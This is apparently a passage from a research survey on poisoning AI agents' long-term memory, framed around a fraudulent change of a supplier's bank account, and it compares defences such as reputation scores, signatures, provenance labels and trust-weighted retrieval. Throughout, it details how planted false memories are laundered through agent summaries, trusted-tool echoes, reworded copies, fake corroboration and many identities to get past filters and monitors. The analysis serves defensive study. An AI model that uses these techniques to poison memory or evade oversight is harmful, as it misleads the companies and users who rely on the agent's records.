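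This is a poor result, but Wei and colleagues designed the check for memories that an agent has just retrieved, while Li and colleagues used it to decide what to store. The samples were also small. With Claude, other filters were each tested on between 48 and 64 false claims, and with so few cases, a check that really rejects a few percent of false claims could easily reject none.

Li and colleagues looked at 553 cases in which the memory held one false belief and no competing true belief. The consumer asserted the false belief in 97% to 99% of them, depending on the model. A high rate is unsurprising because the consumer had no other source, but it means the consumer can't be relied on to question false beliefs that a filter missed.

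False beliefs misled the consumer much less often when a competing true belief was present. In 160 cases with one true and one false belief, the consumer gave only the false answer 15% of the time. In another 46 cases it gave both answers. All of these cases came from one type of scenario, in which an authoritative source later confirms the truth, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. If the effect holds, a filter that rejects contradictions does extra harm when the first claim to arrive is false, because it blocks the true claim that would have protected the consumer.

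### Counting independent sources

Li and colleagues also tested a rule that admits a claim only if it cites two independent sources, counting near-identical texts as one. Across the four models, the rule admitted 12% to 31% of false claims and only 5% to 13% of true ones. In the 60 basic scenarios, it admitted no claims, partly because it counted only the sources cited with a claim, not support that another agent had found. A rule that pooled the agents' sources might do better.

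Li and colleagues tested what the rule responds to by giving one agent two sources for the same claim. They varied whether the claim was true and how the second source was related to the first. They also ran a version of the rule that was given an exact record of which sources had copied which, information no real system would have. The table shows how often each version stored the claim, based on 20 to 40 scenarios per figure.

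| Second source | Two-source rule, false claim | Two-source rule, true claim | Copying known, false claim | Copying known, true claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-for-word copy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reworded copy | 72% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Independent restatement | 90% | 100% | 95% | 90% |

A lie can pass the ordinary rule if a copy of it is reworded. Perfect knowledge of copying prevents this, but the rule then rejects every true claim with only one original source. It also accepts nearly every false claim made by two independent sources. Better detection of copies would therefore improve the filter but not solve the cold-start dilemma.

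Agents that share a memory can also agree simply because they repeat claims they read there. When Li and colleagues stopped the Claude agents from reading the shared memory, the number of claims the agents proposed fell from 8.3 to 2.2 per scenario, while the number of false claims stayed at about 0.5. An attacker can similarly create agreement by getting agents to restate his claim. This is a form of laundering, which means transforming a claim in a way that hides its untrusted origin.

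The most successful filter in the benchmark ignored the number of sources and admitted claims backed by a recent source of an authoritative type, unless something contradicted them. With it, the consumer gave false answers in 6% to 9% of scenarios. But in one group of basic scenarios the filter admitted nothing, and the consumer answered none of them correctly. The filter also depended on accurate labels. When Li and colleagues labelled reworded false copies as official register documents instead of web text, the rate of false answers in the scenarios with those copies rose from 0% to 70%.

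### Keeping a record for each source

Instead of relying on labels, a system can work out from experience how reliable each source is. The usual method goes back to a reputation model that Jøsang and Ismail proposed in 2002. The system starts each source with α good marks and β bad ones, written Beta(α, β), and adds a mark whenever a report turns out right or wrong. After g good reports and b bad ones, its trust in the source is

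T = (α + g) / (α + β + g + b).

This is the mean of a Beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible rate of good reports is, given the marks so far. The designer chooses the starting marks based on how far to trust newcomers. Beta(2, 1) starts them at about 0.667, while a more suspicious designer might choose Beta(1, 4), which starts them at 0.2.

Solving for g shows how many good reports in a row a new source needs to reach a given level of trust:

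g ≥ [T(α + β) − α] / (1 − T).

For T = 0.9, a source that starts from Beta(2, 1) needs (2.7 − 2)/0.1 = 7 good reports, while one that starts from Beta(1, 4) needs (4.5 − 1)/0.1 = 35.

*SuperLocalMemory* starts agents at Beta(2, 1) in its evaluation, but trust grows more slowly there than in the simple model. The agent that later turned bad had a trust score of only 0.902 after 100 good operations, whereas 100 full good reports would have raised it to 102/103, or 0.99. Those operations raised its trust about as much as seven full reports would have. At that rate, an agent starting from Beta(1, 4) would need about 490 good operations to reach 0.9.

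*SuperLocalMemory* blocks only agents whose trust is below 0.3, however, so newcomers can write immediately, whether they are honest or malicious. In the simple model, a new attacker is blocked only after its fourth bad mark, which lowers its trust to 2/7, or about 0.286.

An attacker also loses trust only if the system notices something wrong. *SuperLocalMemory* lists a write that contradicts other content as one warning sign. Like other consistency checks, this misses a lie about something the system has no information on. It could also lower trust in an honest agent that correctly reports a change of bank details. The simulated attacker was easier to catch because it contradicted other content.

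Even so, the score fell slowly. The evaluation gave each agent 200 operations, so this attacker had 100 left when it turned bad, and its score ended at 0.249. That is only a little below the threshold, so the attacker had probably made most of its bad writes before the system would have blocked it. The simple model helps explain how a good record delays blocking, since a source with no history can collect three bad marks and still write, while one with seven good reports can collect 20.

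### One important lie among many true reports

A single score also hides a lie about one important subject among true reports about others. In the simple model, a source that starts from Beta(2, 1) and makes 100 true reports and one false one has a trust of 102/104, or 0.98. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in connected cars, which tell each other about objects that some of them can't see. A compromised car might report everything correctly except for one approaching vehicle.

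One system keeps a general score for each car. When a car's reports about an object repeatedly conflict with the evidence, the system adds a separate Beta record for that car and object. The lowest score among these records limits trust in the car, so true reports about other objects can't offset the false ones. In simulated driving scenes, the system detected more attacks than earlier defences and raised fewer false alarms.

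An agent's memory could also keep separate records for each source and subject, but this would work less well for suppliers than for driving. Liu and colleagues look for errors that persist over many frames, whereas a supplier's false account number can cause harm the first time the agent uses it. Other cars can also see a disputed object, but if the only message about a new account comes from the person who claims to own it, the agent has nothing to compare it with.

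Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, keep track of which AI agents give correct answers to which kinds of question. They represent each question as a vector φ of length 1. Each agent has a matrix M, which starts at zero. After an answer, the system updates the matrix to

γM + ηcφφᵀ,

where c is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, γ makes old evidence fade, and η sets the weight of new evidence. When the next question arrives, the agent's score is φᵀMφ. This is high if the agent has answered similar questions correctly.

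If φ is at right angles to the vectors of all earlier questions, the score is zero for every agent, good or bad. It is also zero for an agent that has never answered anything. Once there was some history, choosing answers by score was more accurate than majority voting, and accuracy improved as the system received feedback on more questions. But Feng and colleagues' method needs an outside source to identify the right answers. For a bank account, that feedback may come only when a supplier complains that it hasn't been paid. An agent that promotes a learned rule after it has worked several times also needs reliable feedback.

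### The price of a good record

A patient attacker can earn a good record by telling the truth for a while. If the threshold is 0.9, the attacker needs seven good reports starting from a Beta(2, 1) prior, or 35 starting from Beta(1, 4). An honest newcomer needs the same number, because the formula counts reports without considering the motives behind them.

Suppose a system trusts a new source only after it has sent g good reports, each of which costs c to make. This waiting period deters an attacker only if gc is greater than G, the amount he expects to gain from a later lie. An honest newcomer must also spend gc before the system trusts its information. Raising g deters more attackers, but it also shuts out newcomers who have little to report. A new supplier might send an agent only a few messages before its first invoice is due, while a fraudster seeking one large payment can send 35 accurate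 emails first. The fraudster may also spend less per report if the system gives credit for facts that he can copy from a public website.

"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) explains why this problem is hard to avoid when new names are free. In its model, players from a large population are randomly paired in each round of a repeated game, and each can cooperate or cheat. Players come and go, and sometimes make mistakes.

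To deter cheating, an established name has to be worth more than a new one by at least what a player gains from cheating. Other players can't distinguish an honest newcomer from a returning cheat, so both get the lower value. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable convention achieves significantly more cooperation than one in which newcomers accept worse treatment until they have established themselves.

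An entry fee makes a new name costly, so a community can trust newcomers at once, but the fee also keeps out people who expect to gain little from joining. Alternatively, an authority can issue each person one free name that they can't replace, using encryption so that it doesn't learn which name belongs to whom.

### Many names for one attacker

John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) shows that, under realistic conditions, a system can't prevent an attacker from using many names at the same time unless a central authority certifies identities. Requiring each participant to solve a computational puzzle limits the number of false identities only if the system tests everyone at once and no attacker has much more computing power than an ordinary participant. If the system instead accepts newcomers when a certain number of existing members vouch for them, an attacker who controls that many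 members can add as many more as he likes.

This undermines any defence that assumes an honest majority. An attacker can become the majority just by writing more texts, without corrupting any honest source. Zou and colleagues' attack on document collections used five planted texts per question. If all five are among the ten passages that RobustRAG reads, its guarantee no longer holds.

How well these results apply to AI agents depends on who can write to the memory. Email senders and websites can easily get new names. Inside a company, an operator can register every agent and refuse to give a blocked one a new name, which removes much of the problem that Friedman and Resnick describe. But agents with separate names don't necessarily provide independent evidence. A dozen agents that run on the same model may all make the same mistake, so Feng and colleagues also record which agents tend to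 be right or wrong together.

Two other differences make matters worse for agents. Players in Friedman and Resnick's game learn when a partner has cheated them, but a false memory may go unnoticed for months, and a source can't lose its reputation for a lie that nobody discovers. Distrust in the game harms the newcomer, but an agent's distrust can also harm the company using it, which may pay the wrong account if the agent ignores a genuine change of bank details.

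The supplier case has an advantage over Douceur's setting because suitable authorities often exist. The supplier's bank knows who owns the account, and the company probably had the supplier's phone number before the email arrived. The company would learn more from one call to that number than from any quantity of matching emails from unknown senders.

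## What does vouching at the moment of storage achieve?

When the supplier confirms its new account over a known phone number, the company can trust the account because it already trusted the number. All vouching extends existing trust to something new in this way.

An endorsement can cover who wrote a claim, what an agent may do with it, or whether it is true. A signature shows that a message came from the holder of a particular key, and a manager's approval settles whether the agent may make a payment. The bank knows who owns the account being paid, but neither the signature nor the approval shows this. Most systems that check memories at storage address authorship or permitted use, and it is easy to mistake their guarantees for guarantees of truth.

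### Valid signatures on false statements

*MutMem* (Saidi, 2026) describes a memory in which digital signatures let an auditor tell an authorised change from tampering. Saidi distinguishes four properties: the record survives, an authorised party made each change, nobody has altered it since, and its claim is true. Cryptography can support the first three but not the last.

In evaluating MutMem, Saidi took 100 of the questions that Zou and colleagues used to attack document collections and submitted five false passages for each. MutMem admitted all 500 with valid signed records and quarantined none, although a separate quality check turned away 1,120 attempts to store clean passages in the same run. The signatures worked as designed and correctly recorded who had submitted each passage.

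MutMem did keep the false passages out of its answers, but by other means: a classifier that labels passages as likely poison when several from one session open with the same unusual, question-like phrase. With the labels switched off, false passages were among the top five search results for 94 of the 100 questions, and 40% of the answers were right. With the labels on, none reached the top five and accuracy rose to 65%. Saidi had tuned the classifier on the same 100 questions, so it may do worse on other attacks. A single passage with a suspicious opening stays "unverified", so one false email about a bank account would probably be stored with a valid signature and no warning.

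### How a false claim loses its history

An attacker can defeat a check on authorship by getting a trusted party to write the claim for him. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three channels for this kind of laundering:

- In self-summarisation, the agent reads untrusted text and stores a paraphrase as its own note.
- In a trusted-tool echo, a tool that the system trusts returns text that the attacker supplied, as when a search of a company's support tickets returns one that he wrote.
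- In manufactured corroboration, the attacker plants several items that agree with each other.

One response is to record what each memory came from. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, sign every entry and link it to the entries that were in the model's context when the agent wrote it. Each link has a weight w between 0 and 1 for how much the parent influenced the new entry. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, and a new entry c gets the level

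trust(c) = max trust(p), over parents p with w(p, c) > τ.

A derived entry takes the least trusted label among the parents whose influence exceeds the threshold τ. So if a chain starts with an untrusted entry and the influence at every link exceeds τ, the last entry is also untrusted, however many summaries lie between. In a scripted test, signatures alone stopped entries from an unregistered writer, but not two attacks in which the poisoned entries carried the agent's own valid signature. The derivation record stopped all three attacks.

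The theorem depends on the weights. In one schedule that Ouyang and Hou tried, the first link weighs 0.9 and each later one 0.7 times the one before, so the fifth weighs 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, an entry can be traced back through one summary but not through five. When no link exceeds the threshold, MemLineage labels the entry trusted. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge that an attacker could exploit this by fooling the model that scores the links. Operators can make "untrusted" the default instead, but this causes more false alarms.

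Louck built gates of this type with both defaults and compared them with TMA-NM, a design that labels memories by origin. The table shows how often attacks through each channel succeeded and how often the gates authorised legitimate actions, across three models.

| Gate | Summary | Tool echo | Planted agreement | Legitimate, origin clear | Legitimate, origin unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation links, trusted by default | 78% | 74% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
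| Derivation links, untrusted by default | 0% | 74% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Origin labels (TMA-NM) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The figures are for Louck's versions of these gates, not MemLineage's own code. They still show that changing the default helps with summaries but severely hinders legitimate actions, and that it doesn't help when a tool repeats an attacker's text.

### Labels that survive a rewrite

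In TMA-NM, a monitor outside the model labels every item when it enters memory. The label depends on whether the item came from the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself, or an untrusted outside source. Items from the user or a trusted tool can support a consequential action, such as a payment. The agent's own notes can only serve as information, and outside material can't support an action at all.

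Derived items inherit these labels. If the agent summarises an untrusted email, the summary stays untrusted however harmless it sounds. The monitor doesn't trace what happens inside a tool. It labels a tool's output trusted only if the tool is on an approved list and every input to the call was trusted.

An untrusted value can gain authority if at least two independent trusted parties confirm it or if a user authorises the specific action. Parties are independent if they have different cryptographic identities and administrators and share no upstream source of data. A user's authorisation covers one tool, one value and one amount, works once, and lapses if anything changes between approval and execution. The text "bank-confirmed" inside an email does not count as confirmation, because the monitor judges a confirmation by where it came from.

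When the agent proposes a payment, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Take the account number v and find the untrusted memories U that suggest it.
2. If there are none, allow the payment.
3. Otherwise, count the independent trusted parties that confirm v. If there are at least two, elevate the memories in U and allow the payment.
4. If a user has freshly authorised this exact payment, use up the authorisation and allow it.
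5. Otherwise, deny it.

Suppose an email announces that a long-standing supplier has a new account. The monitor labels the email untrusted, and the agent's summary inherits the label. When an invoice arrives, the agent proposes to pay the new account, and U contains the summary. The bank's service lists the new account, but the company's supplier register still has the old one. One confirmation isn't enough, so the payment waits for a user. A clerk calls the supplier and authorises the payment. The authorisation covers only that payment and doesn't elevate the memory, so next month's invoice will need another authorisation unless the clerk also updates the register. Both sources would then list the new account, and payments would go through without a user.

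If a fraudster sent the email, the labels are the same. The difference shows up only when the bank gives a different account or the supplier tells the clerk that nothing has changed.

Two details of the algorithm matter for new truths. If the agent proposes to pay the old account, no untrusted memory suggests that value, so step 2 allows the payment at once, even if the supplier has closed the account. The rule for tools can also hinder checking. If the agent asks the bank whether the supplier owns account X, and X comes from the email, the call has an untrusted input, so the rule, read literally, makes the bank's reply untrusted too. The agent would instead have to ask which account the supplier holds, using the supplier's name from the register, and compare the answer with the email.

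In tests with eight models, laundering attacks succeeded 68% of the time against an undefended agent and never against TMA-NM. Louck also reports that TMA-NM authorised every legitimate action that the undefended agent did, provided the action had two vouchers behind it. TMA-NM sent every legitimate action without that support to a user. In an ablation that removed the route through vouchers, still no attacks succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. Vouching therefore lets the agent use outside information, while the security comes from the labels.

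### What the theorems cover

Louck proves three theorems about a small model of writing, retrieving and acting on memories. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of k = 2 vouching parties. A program called a model checker examines every state the model can reach. A state is secure if no item of untrusted origin has authorised a consequential action without the backing of k independent trusted parties or a fresh user authorisation.

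The theorems use the idea of a malleable defence. A defence D gives each item x a level of authority D(x), where untrusted < agent < trusted. D is malleable if some sequence t of laundering steps raises the level of some item x, so that D(t(x)) > D(x).

1. Any gate that decides by an item's content, or by a derivation link that depends on content, is malleable and can reach an insecure state. The checker finds a three-step example: store an untrusted item, paraphrase it, act on it.
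2. Without a fixed origin label at the time of writing, the system can reach an insecure state.
3. A gate that uses fixed origins, and elevates items only through k independent trusted parties or a user authorisation, isn't malleable. All 3,270 reachable states are secure.

The model checker also confirms that each step preserves security from any state that meets a specified condition. Louck then argues by hand that this reasoning holds for any number of memories or sessions.

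Security in this sense is about authorisation. A gate that refused every payment would be secure, and so would one that paid a fraudster's account because two registers had recorded it by mistake. The sufficiency theorem is less surprising than it sounds because, as Louck points out, the gate's condition for acting is the definition of security. The check does show that no roundabout sequence of writing, paraphrasing and elevating can get past that condition.

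The guarantees also hold only if the monitor labels every channel correctly. Encrypted connections and signed tool responses make this realistic for software, but it is harder when people pass information along. If a clerk pastes the supplier's email into the chat, an outsider's words arrive through the user's own channel, and a monitor that labels whole messages would label them as trusted.

### Limiting how far a channel can move a belief

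The defence in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* uses degrees of trust. Its memory holds a probability for each possible value of a fact, and each new report has a reliability

r = min(provenance, content),

where provenance is the trust in the channel and content measures how confident the wording sounds. Wording alone would be a poor guide, since falsehoods phrased as confirmed facts scored 0.96. With the minimum, confident wording can't lift a report above its channel.

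If a fact has two candidate values, a report multiplies the odds of the value it asserts by r/(1 − r), where r is the reliability of the channel. At r = 0.5 the odds stay the same. At r = 0.2 they fall to a quarter of what they were, so each time a low-trust channel repeats a lie, the lie becomes less probable.

In the flood experiment, four trusted reports established the truth, and an attacker then sent up to 50 false ones through a channel with a trust of 0.2. The attack never succeeded in 400 trials at each flood size. By contrast, a memory that keeps the latest value failed after one false report, and one that counts reports failed after ten.

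The defence held for channels with a trust of up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55, which the odds formula helps explain. If trusted reports have r = 0.9, four of them multiply the odds of the truth by 9⁴ = 6,561. Fifty lies at r = 0.54 multiply the odds of the lie by only about 3,000, but at r = 0.55 they multiply them by about 22,800, which outweighs the trusted reports. With enough repetitions, a lie would win at any trust above 0.5. This break-even point falls as the number of candidate values rises. If a report spreads its remaining probability evenly over the alternatives, as in the paper's basic update rule, the break-even point for n values is 1/n. With six candidates, even a channel with a trust of 0.2 could make a lie more probable, so an attacker might begin by adding candidates.

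The experiment gave every source its correct trust level in advance, which a real system would have to work out. Laundering worked here too. When the attacker sent the lie through a trusted tool, his success rate returned to 100%, and it fell to zero only in a simulation where the lie kept its low trust after passing through the tool. The rule also discounts true corrections. When a reliable source sent them through a channel with a trust of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average. With two candidates and r = 0.3, the system treats each true correction as evidence that the correction is false.

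### Permission for some uses but not others

A claim that can't authorise a payment may still be worth remembering. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, sort claims into five kinds according to how much they bind the agent: description, attribute, preference, rule and permission. Each claim also has an authority, the strongest kind that its source can establish. The user's own sentences can establish anything up to a permission for that user, while an outside document can establish only a description of what it contains. A claim c serves at the level

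λ(c) = min(kind, authority).

For each request, the system determines what level of claim the answer needs and retrieves only claims at or above that level. For anything above a description, the claim's authority must also cover the person concerned.

A description is enough for the agent to report the new account number when the user asks what the supplier's email said, but not to make a payment. The system refuses any tool call containing an identifier that the user didn't type and that appears only in memories below the level of an attribute. The agent can therefore mention the stored account number but can't pay it. If the clerk writes, "Remember that this supplier's account is now X," the claim rises to the level the clerk asked for. SAFE-Mem is designed to label each sentence by its source, so that this request doesn't raise the level of an email pasted below it.

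Li and colleagues prove that a claim drawn from outside documents and not endorsed by a user can never serve a request that needs more than description-level authority. The channel sets the claim's authority at description, and derived claims take the lowest authority among their sources. Since λ is a minimum, it can't exceed description. The proof doesn't depend on the claim's text or the number of copies.

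The result applies only when the system recognises what a request needs, and a language model makes that judgment. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human labels in 85.3% of cases on whether a request needed more than a description. In credential-harvesting attacks, it judged that 44.1% of the requests needed only a description, and the result offers no protection in those cases.

On the benchmark from *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, SAFE-Mem cut the share of attacks that succeeded with GPT-5.6-terra from 26.7% to 2.6%. It also raised the agent's recall of what users had asked it to remember from 75.9% to 86.3%. TMA-NM stopped about as many attacks, but recall was only 2% to 10% across four models. Recall was this low because Li and colleagues had TMA-NM withhold everything derived from outside content, and most of what users ask an agent to remember arrives alongside such content. The system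 Louck proposed is less strict, restricting the agent's actions but not its answers. When Li and colleagues applied TMA-NM only to security-relevant values, 39.4% of attacks succeeded on GPT-4o-mini, partly because the benchmark counts an attack as successful if the agent either acts on a planted memory or endorses it in an answer.

### Approvals that people can reuse

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) keeps untrusted memory away from the main model. A second model, which has no tools, searches that memory and passes on references that the main model can't read. Before a remembered value reaches a sensitive tool, a confirmation gate displays the exact value, its source and the user's instruction, and a person or a verifying model accepts or rejects the value. PerMIT also treats pasted text as untrusted. Jiang and colleagues use the proof-checking language Lean to prove that every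 argument reaching a sensitive tool is one that the user typed or approved for that tool.

PerMIT ties each approval to a user, a value and a tool, but not to a task, a time or the other details of the call. If a clerk approves an account for one supplier's invoice, the agent could later use the payment tool to pay another supplier's invoice to that account without asking. Louck's authorisations are narrower, and so are the permits in *Agenra* (2026), which cover one exact call and expire even if the tool fails. Reusable approvals mean fewer interruptions, but a mistaken one can do harm more than once.

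Approvals can also add up across a community. Once N members have approved an item for a tool, everybody can use it there without confirmation. If somebody rejects it first, promotion stops and a panel of later users votes. Jiang and colleagues bound the chance that a poisoned item gets through in a single attempt by adding a term for each route. The term for the direct route is

(1 − q)^(N − f),

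where f is the number of identities the attacker controls and q is a lower bound on the chance that an honest reviewer notices the poison. With N = 10, f = 3 and q = 0.5, this is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%.

The formula's result depends heavily on q. Reviewers who have only a well-copied notice about a bank account to judge will rarely detect a problem, and at q = 0.05 the term rises to about 70%. An attacker with ten identities needs no honest reviewer. In the experiments, communities of up to 90 agents promoted none of 12 planted payloads, but those were direct injections, and plausible false facts would probably be harder to spot. Jiang and colleagues say that trust in PerMIT means provenance and authorisation, not factual correctness.

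### Who vouches for a new voucher?

One objection to all these designs is that they only move the cold start from the claim to the voucher. If the company connected a bank's confirmation service yesterday, that service has no more of a track record with the agent than the supplier's email does. If an existing voucher must endorse the service, the agent needs a reason to trust that voucher too.

In practice, the chain of vouching ends with somebody's decision. MemLineage relies on a registry of keys, TMA-NM relies on a list of approved tools and trusted parties, and PerMIT's bound depends on a limit to the number of identities an attacker has. Letting existing vouchers admit new ones would risk the false-identity attack that Douceur described.

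Louck replies that security always depends on trusting something, and that the aim is to keep the set of trusted things small and explicit. To make TMA-NM act on a false memory, an attacker must forge an origin label, compromise two independent trusted parties, or take over the channel through which users authorise actions. Rewording or repeating the false claim doesn't help.

Moving the problem also makes it easier. One voucher can serve thousands of claims, so a company can justify investigating it thoroughly. The company can also build up a record for a new bank service before relying on it, by testing it on accounts whose owners are already known. It can't do this for a new account number. Testing won't expose a service that gives correct answers until a valuable payment comes along, but attacking a bank's service is much harder than sending an email.

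### When a voucher is wrong

Suppose a voucher confirms a true claim with probability c = 0.8 and a false one with probability e = 0.05. Requiring its confirmation then lets through 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones, a gap of 75 percentage points. No filter that only reads well-copied notices can come close to that gap, because the voucher has information that the notices lack.

If two vouchers must both confirm and they err independently, the rates are c² and e², or 64% of truths and 0.25% of lies. If their errors on false claims have a correlation of ρ, lies pass at the rate

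e² + ρe(1 − e),

which for ρ = 0.5 is about 2.6%, ten times as high. Most of the protection from a second voucher therefore depends on its independence.

Louck tested this by letting the attacker take over trusted parties. With a threshold of two, no attack succeeded when one party was compromised, but 67% succeeded when two independent parties were. When two compromised parties shared a data source, 67% of attacks succeeded if the monitor counted them separately, and none did if it counted them as one. Raising the threshold to three stopped attacks with two compromised parties. However, the monitor can count parties as one only if their shared source is known. Two registers may buy their data from the same firm without disclosing it, and Louck lists such hidden links as a remaining risk.

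In Louck's design, a mistaken endorsement can also remain in effect after the voucher corrects itself, because the algorithm can raise a value's standing but has no step for lowering it. MutMem has a similar weakness, since anyone who steals a signing key can authorise malicious changes until somebody revokes it.

The user is often the last to vouch for a claim, and users can be careless or deceived. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners and found that only 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully. Li and colleagues note that if an attacker persuades a user to endorse a claim, SAFE-Mem gives it whatever standing the user asked for.

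### Truths that no trusted party has seen

Vouchers are least useful when a fact is very new. On the day a supplier changes banks, the register will be out of date, and other databases may take weeks to catch up. If two vouchers each independently have a 30% chance of having recorded the change, both will confirm it only 9% of the time.

The shortage also affects PerMIT's communities. Agents joined one after another, and an item needed ten approvals from agents that encountered it. In the smallest community, which had 12 agents, only the first few could contribute items that might get ten approvals. No agents joined after the last one to review its discoveries, however useful they were.

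Defenders answer that a missing voucher causes delay, not permanent refusal. TMA-NM refers the item to the user, PerMIT lets individuals approve an item before the community does, and SAFE-Mem still reports what the source said. This is a good answer when the user can find out more, as the clerk does by calling the supplier. If the clerk only rereads the email, approval allows the payment but doesn't make the account any more likely to be genuine.

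A company can prepare for some new facts by letting the supplier vouch for its own details. When the two sign a contract, the company can check the supplier's identity and give it a secure login, which the supplier can later use to announce a change of bank. The company therefore does the hard check at signing, when it has time and other evidence to consult. But it can't arrange this with a source it doesn't know it will need. If a stranger's web page is the first to report that criminals have taken over the supplier's mailbox, TMA-NM would let the agent mention the warning, but not change a payment setting because of it.

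## Can retrieval prefer trusted sources without burying new facts?

An agent can mention a stranger's warning only if its memory system retrieves it. A system that ranks by similarity alone will find the warning, but it will also find well-phrased lies. Some designs therefore also rank memories by how trustworthy their source is. This is meant to put trusted memories first while keeping untrusted ones available when there are no trusted ones.

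### Adding trust to the score

Aegis, whose content screen refused none of the plain lies that Karunanidhi fed it, also ranks memories by trust. It fetches more memories than it needs and scores each one again. Leaving out three further terms, for past usefulness, age and provenance metadata, the score of a memory m for a question q is

score(m) = wₛ · sim(q, m) + wₜ · τ(m),

where sim is the similarity between the memory's vector and the question's, τ is a trust value, and the w's are weights. The trust value depends only on the channel that the memory came through. It is 0 for untrusted channels such as web pages, 0.5 for unknown ones, 0.7 for internal ones such as the user's own messages, and up to 1 for the system itself.

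Suppose an untrusted memory U competes with a trusted memory T, and the two are equal on the terms left out. U ranks higher if

wₛ · sim(U) + wₜ · τ(U) > wₛ · sim(T) + wₜ · τ(T),

which rearranges to

sim(U) − sim(T) > wₜ · [τ(T) − τ(U)] / wₛ.

The right-hand side is the margin, the lead in similarity that an untrusted memory needs to outrank a more trusted one. The trust gap between an internal and an untrusted memory is 0.7. Aegis shipped with wₜ = 0.15 and wₛ = 0.60, which gives a margin of 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175. Karunanidhi also tested a higher trust weight, with wₜ = 0.35 and wₛ = 0.45, which gives a margin of 0.35 × 0.7 / 0.45, or about 0.544. Only the ratio of the weights matters, as *MemX* (2026) notes about its own weighted ranking.

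The table applies both settings to the accounts agent when it has to pay an invoice. The similarities are invented, but the fraudster's lead of 0.32 over the old record matches the average lead that lies had in Karunanidhi's experiment.

| Memory | Trust value | Similarity | Score, shipped weights | Score, raised trust weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old account, entered by a clerk | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.465 | 0.515 |
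| Supplier's genuine notice of a new account | 0 | 0.75 | 0.450 | 0.338 |
| Fraudster's notice, worded like a payment request | 0 | 0.92 | 0.552 | 0.414 |

With the shipped weights, the old account ranks below the fraudster's notice but above the genuine one. With the raised weight, it ranks above both, and rewording the notices could not change that because even a perfect match would score only 0.45.

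### What 360 false memories did to accuracy

Karunanidhi measured the effect with LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides the answer to each question among about 50 chat sessions (roughly 250 exchanges). For 120 of the questions, the store also held the 360 lies that the screen had let through, which came to three per question and made up 1.2% of the corpus. The genuine conversations were labeled internal and the lies untrusted. Claude Sonnet 5 answered each question from the 15 highest-ranked memories, with instructions to abstain if they didn't contain the answer.

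Utility retained, in the table, is the share of the system's unattacked accuracy that remains.

| Set-up | Accuracy | Utility retained | Share of context that was false | Questions where a lie ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lies | 0.850 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Lies, trust ignored | 0.300 | 35% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Lies, shipped weights | 0.317 | 37% | 20.0% | 87% |
| Lies, raised trust weight | 0.475 | 56% | 8.8% | 2% |

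A fifth of 15 slots is three, so without a defence all three lies reached the model on almost every question. On average, they scored 0.32 higher for similarity to the question than the genuine evidence did, well over the shipped margin of 0.175. The shipped weights therefore gained only two correct answers out of 120, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.80, paired test). Karunanidhi reports this as a failure of a default setting in Aegis that a short calculation would have revealed.

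Raising the weight added 21 correct answers (p = 0.0015), but accuracy was still far below 0.850. The change kept lies out of first place, but they filled 1.3 of the 15 slots on average, because a memory only has to outrank the fifteenth-best competitor to reach the model.

Nobody had tested the lies against the retriever, so a more careful attacker could probably gain more than 0.32. The attacker did have the advantage of knowing the questions in advance. That is a lot to assume with a personal assistant, but not with an accounts agent, which will eventually look up where to pay each supplier.

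### When the truth arrives untrusted

In that experiment every untrusted memory was false, so a system could identify the false ones from the label alone. Other evaluations have the same weakness. *TriShieldRAG*, for example, gives sources a trust value of 0.1 if the experimenters tagged them as poisoned. Karunanidhi built two more corpora to break the link between the label and falsehood, and wrote down the predicted results before running the tests.

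In Corpus M, Karunanidhi relabelled a random fifth of the exchanges irrelevant to the answer as untrusted, then added the same lies. About 94% of the untrusted material was now harmless. The raised weight still lifted accuracy from 0.317 to 0.700, so the defence doesn't need a label that picks out lies exactly.

However, the score of 0.700 makes the defence look better than it is. None of the relabelled exchanges contained evidence, so pushing them out of the context lost no useful information and removed distractions. Harmless untrusted memories fell from 6.6% of the context to none. The same weight had reached only 0.475 on the original corpus, which had no such material to remove. Karunanidhi therefore treats 0.700 as an upper bound.

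Corpus N contained no lies. The exchanges containing the answers were labeled untrusted, and everything else was labeled internal. When the system ignored trust, it retrieved evidence for 99.2% of the questions and its accuracy was 0.858. With the raised trust weight, it retrieved no evidence for any question and accuracy fell to 0.042. All 98 questions whose result changed went from right to wrong.

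In this last run the model abstained in 96.2% of cases, which is much better than making something up. But in Corpus N, nothing else in memory answers the question. When a supplier changes banks, the old account details are still in memory. If the weight pushed the change notice out of the search results, the agent would find the old account, see no conflict, and have no reason to abstain. Anyone who can get genuine information labelled untrusted could also use the weight to hide it, and a cautious administrator could hide it accidentally by mislabelling a good source.

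Corpus N is a constructed extreme, since few real systems get all their evidence through untrusted channels. Karunanidhi argues that it nevertheless fixes the rate of loss. If the ranking loses every question whose evidence arrives untrusted and leaves the others alone, losses grow in proportion to the share f of such questions, and accuracy is roughly

0.858 · (1 − f) + 0.042 · f.

With f = 0.1 this is 0.776, so the system fails to answer about a tenth of the questions it could have answered. Karunanidhi measured only the two ends of this line, and f must be a fraction of questions, not of memories. If a question needs three pieces of evidence, and each independently has a 10% chance of being untrusted, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. A young store with fewer than 15 trusted memories has slots to spare, so the weight can't push anything out, but the burying gets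 worse as trusted memories accumulate.

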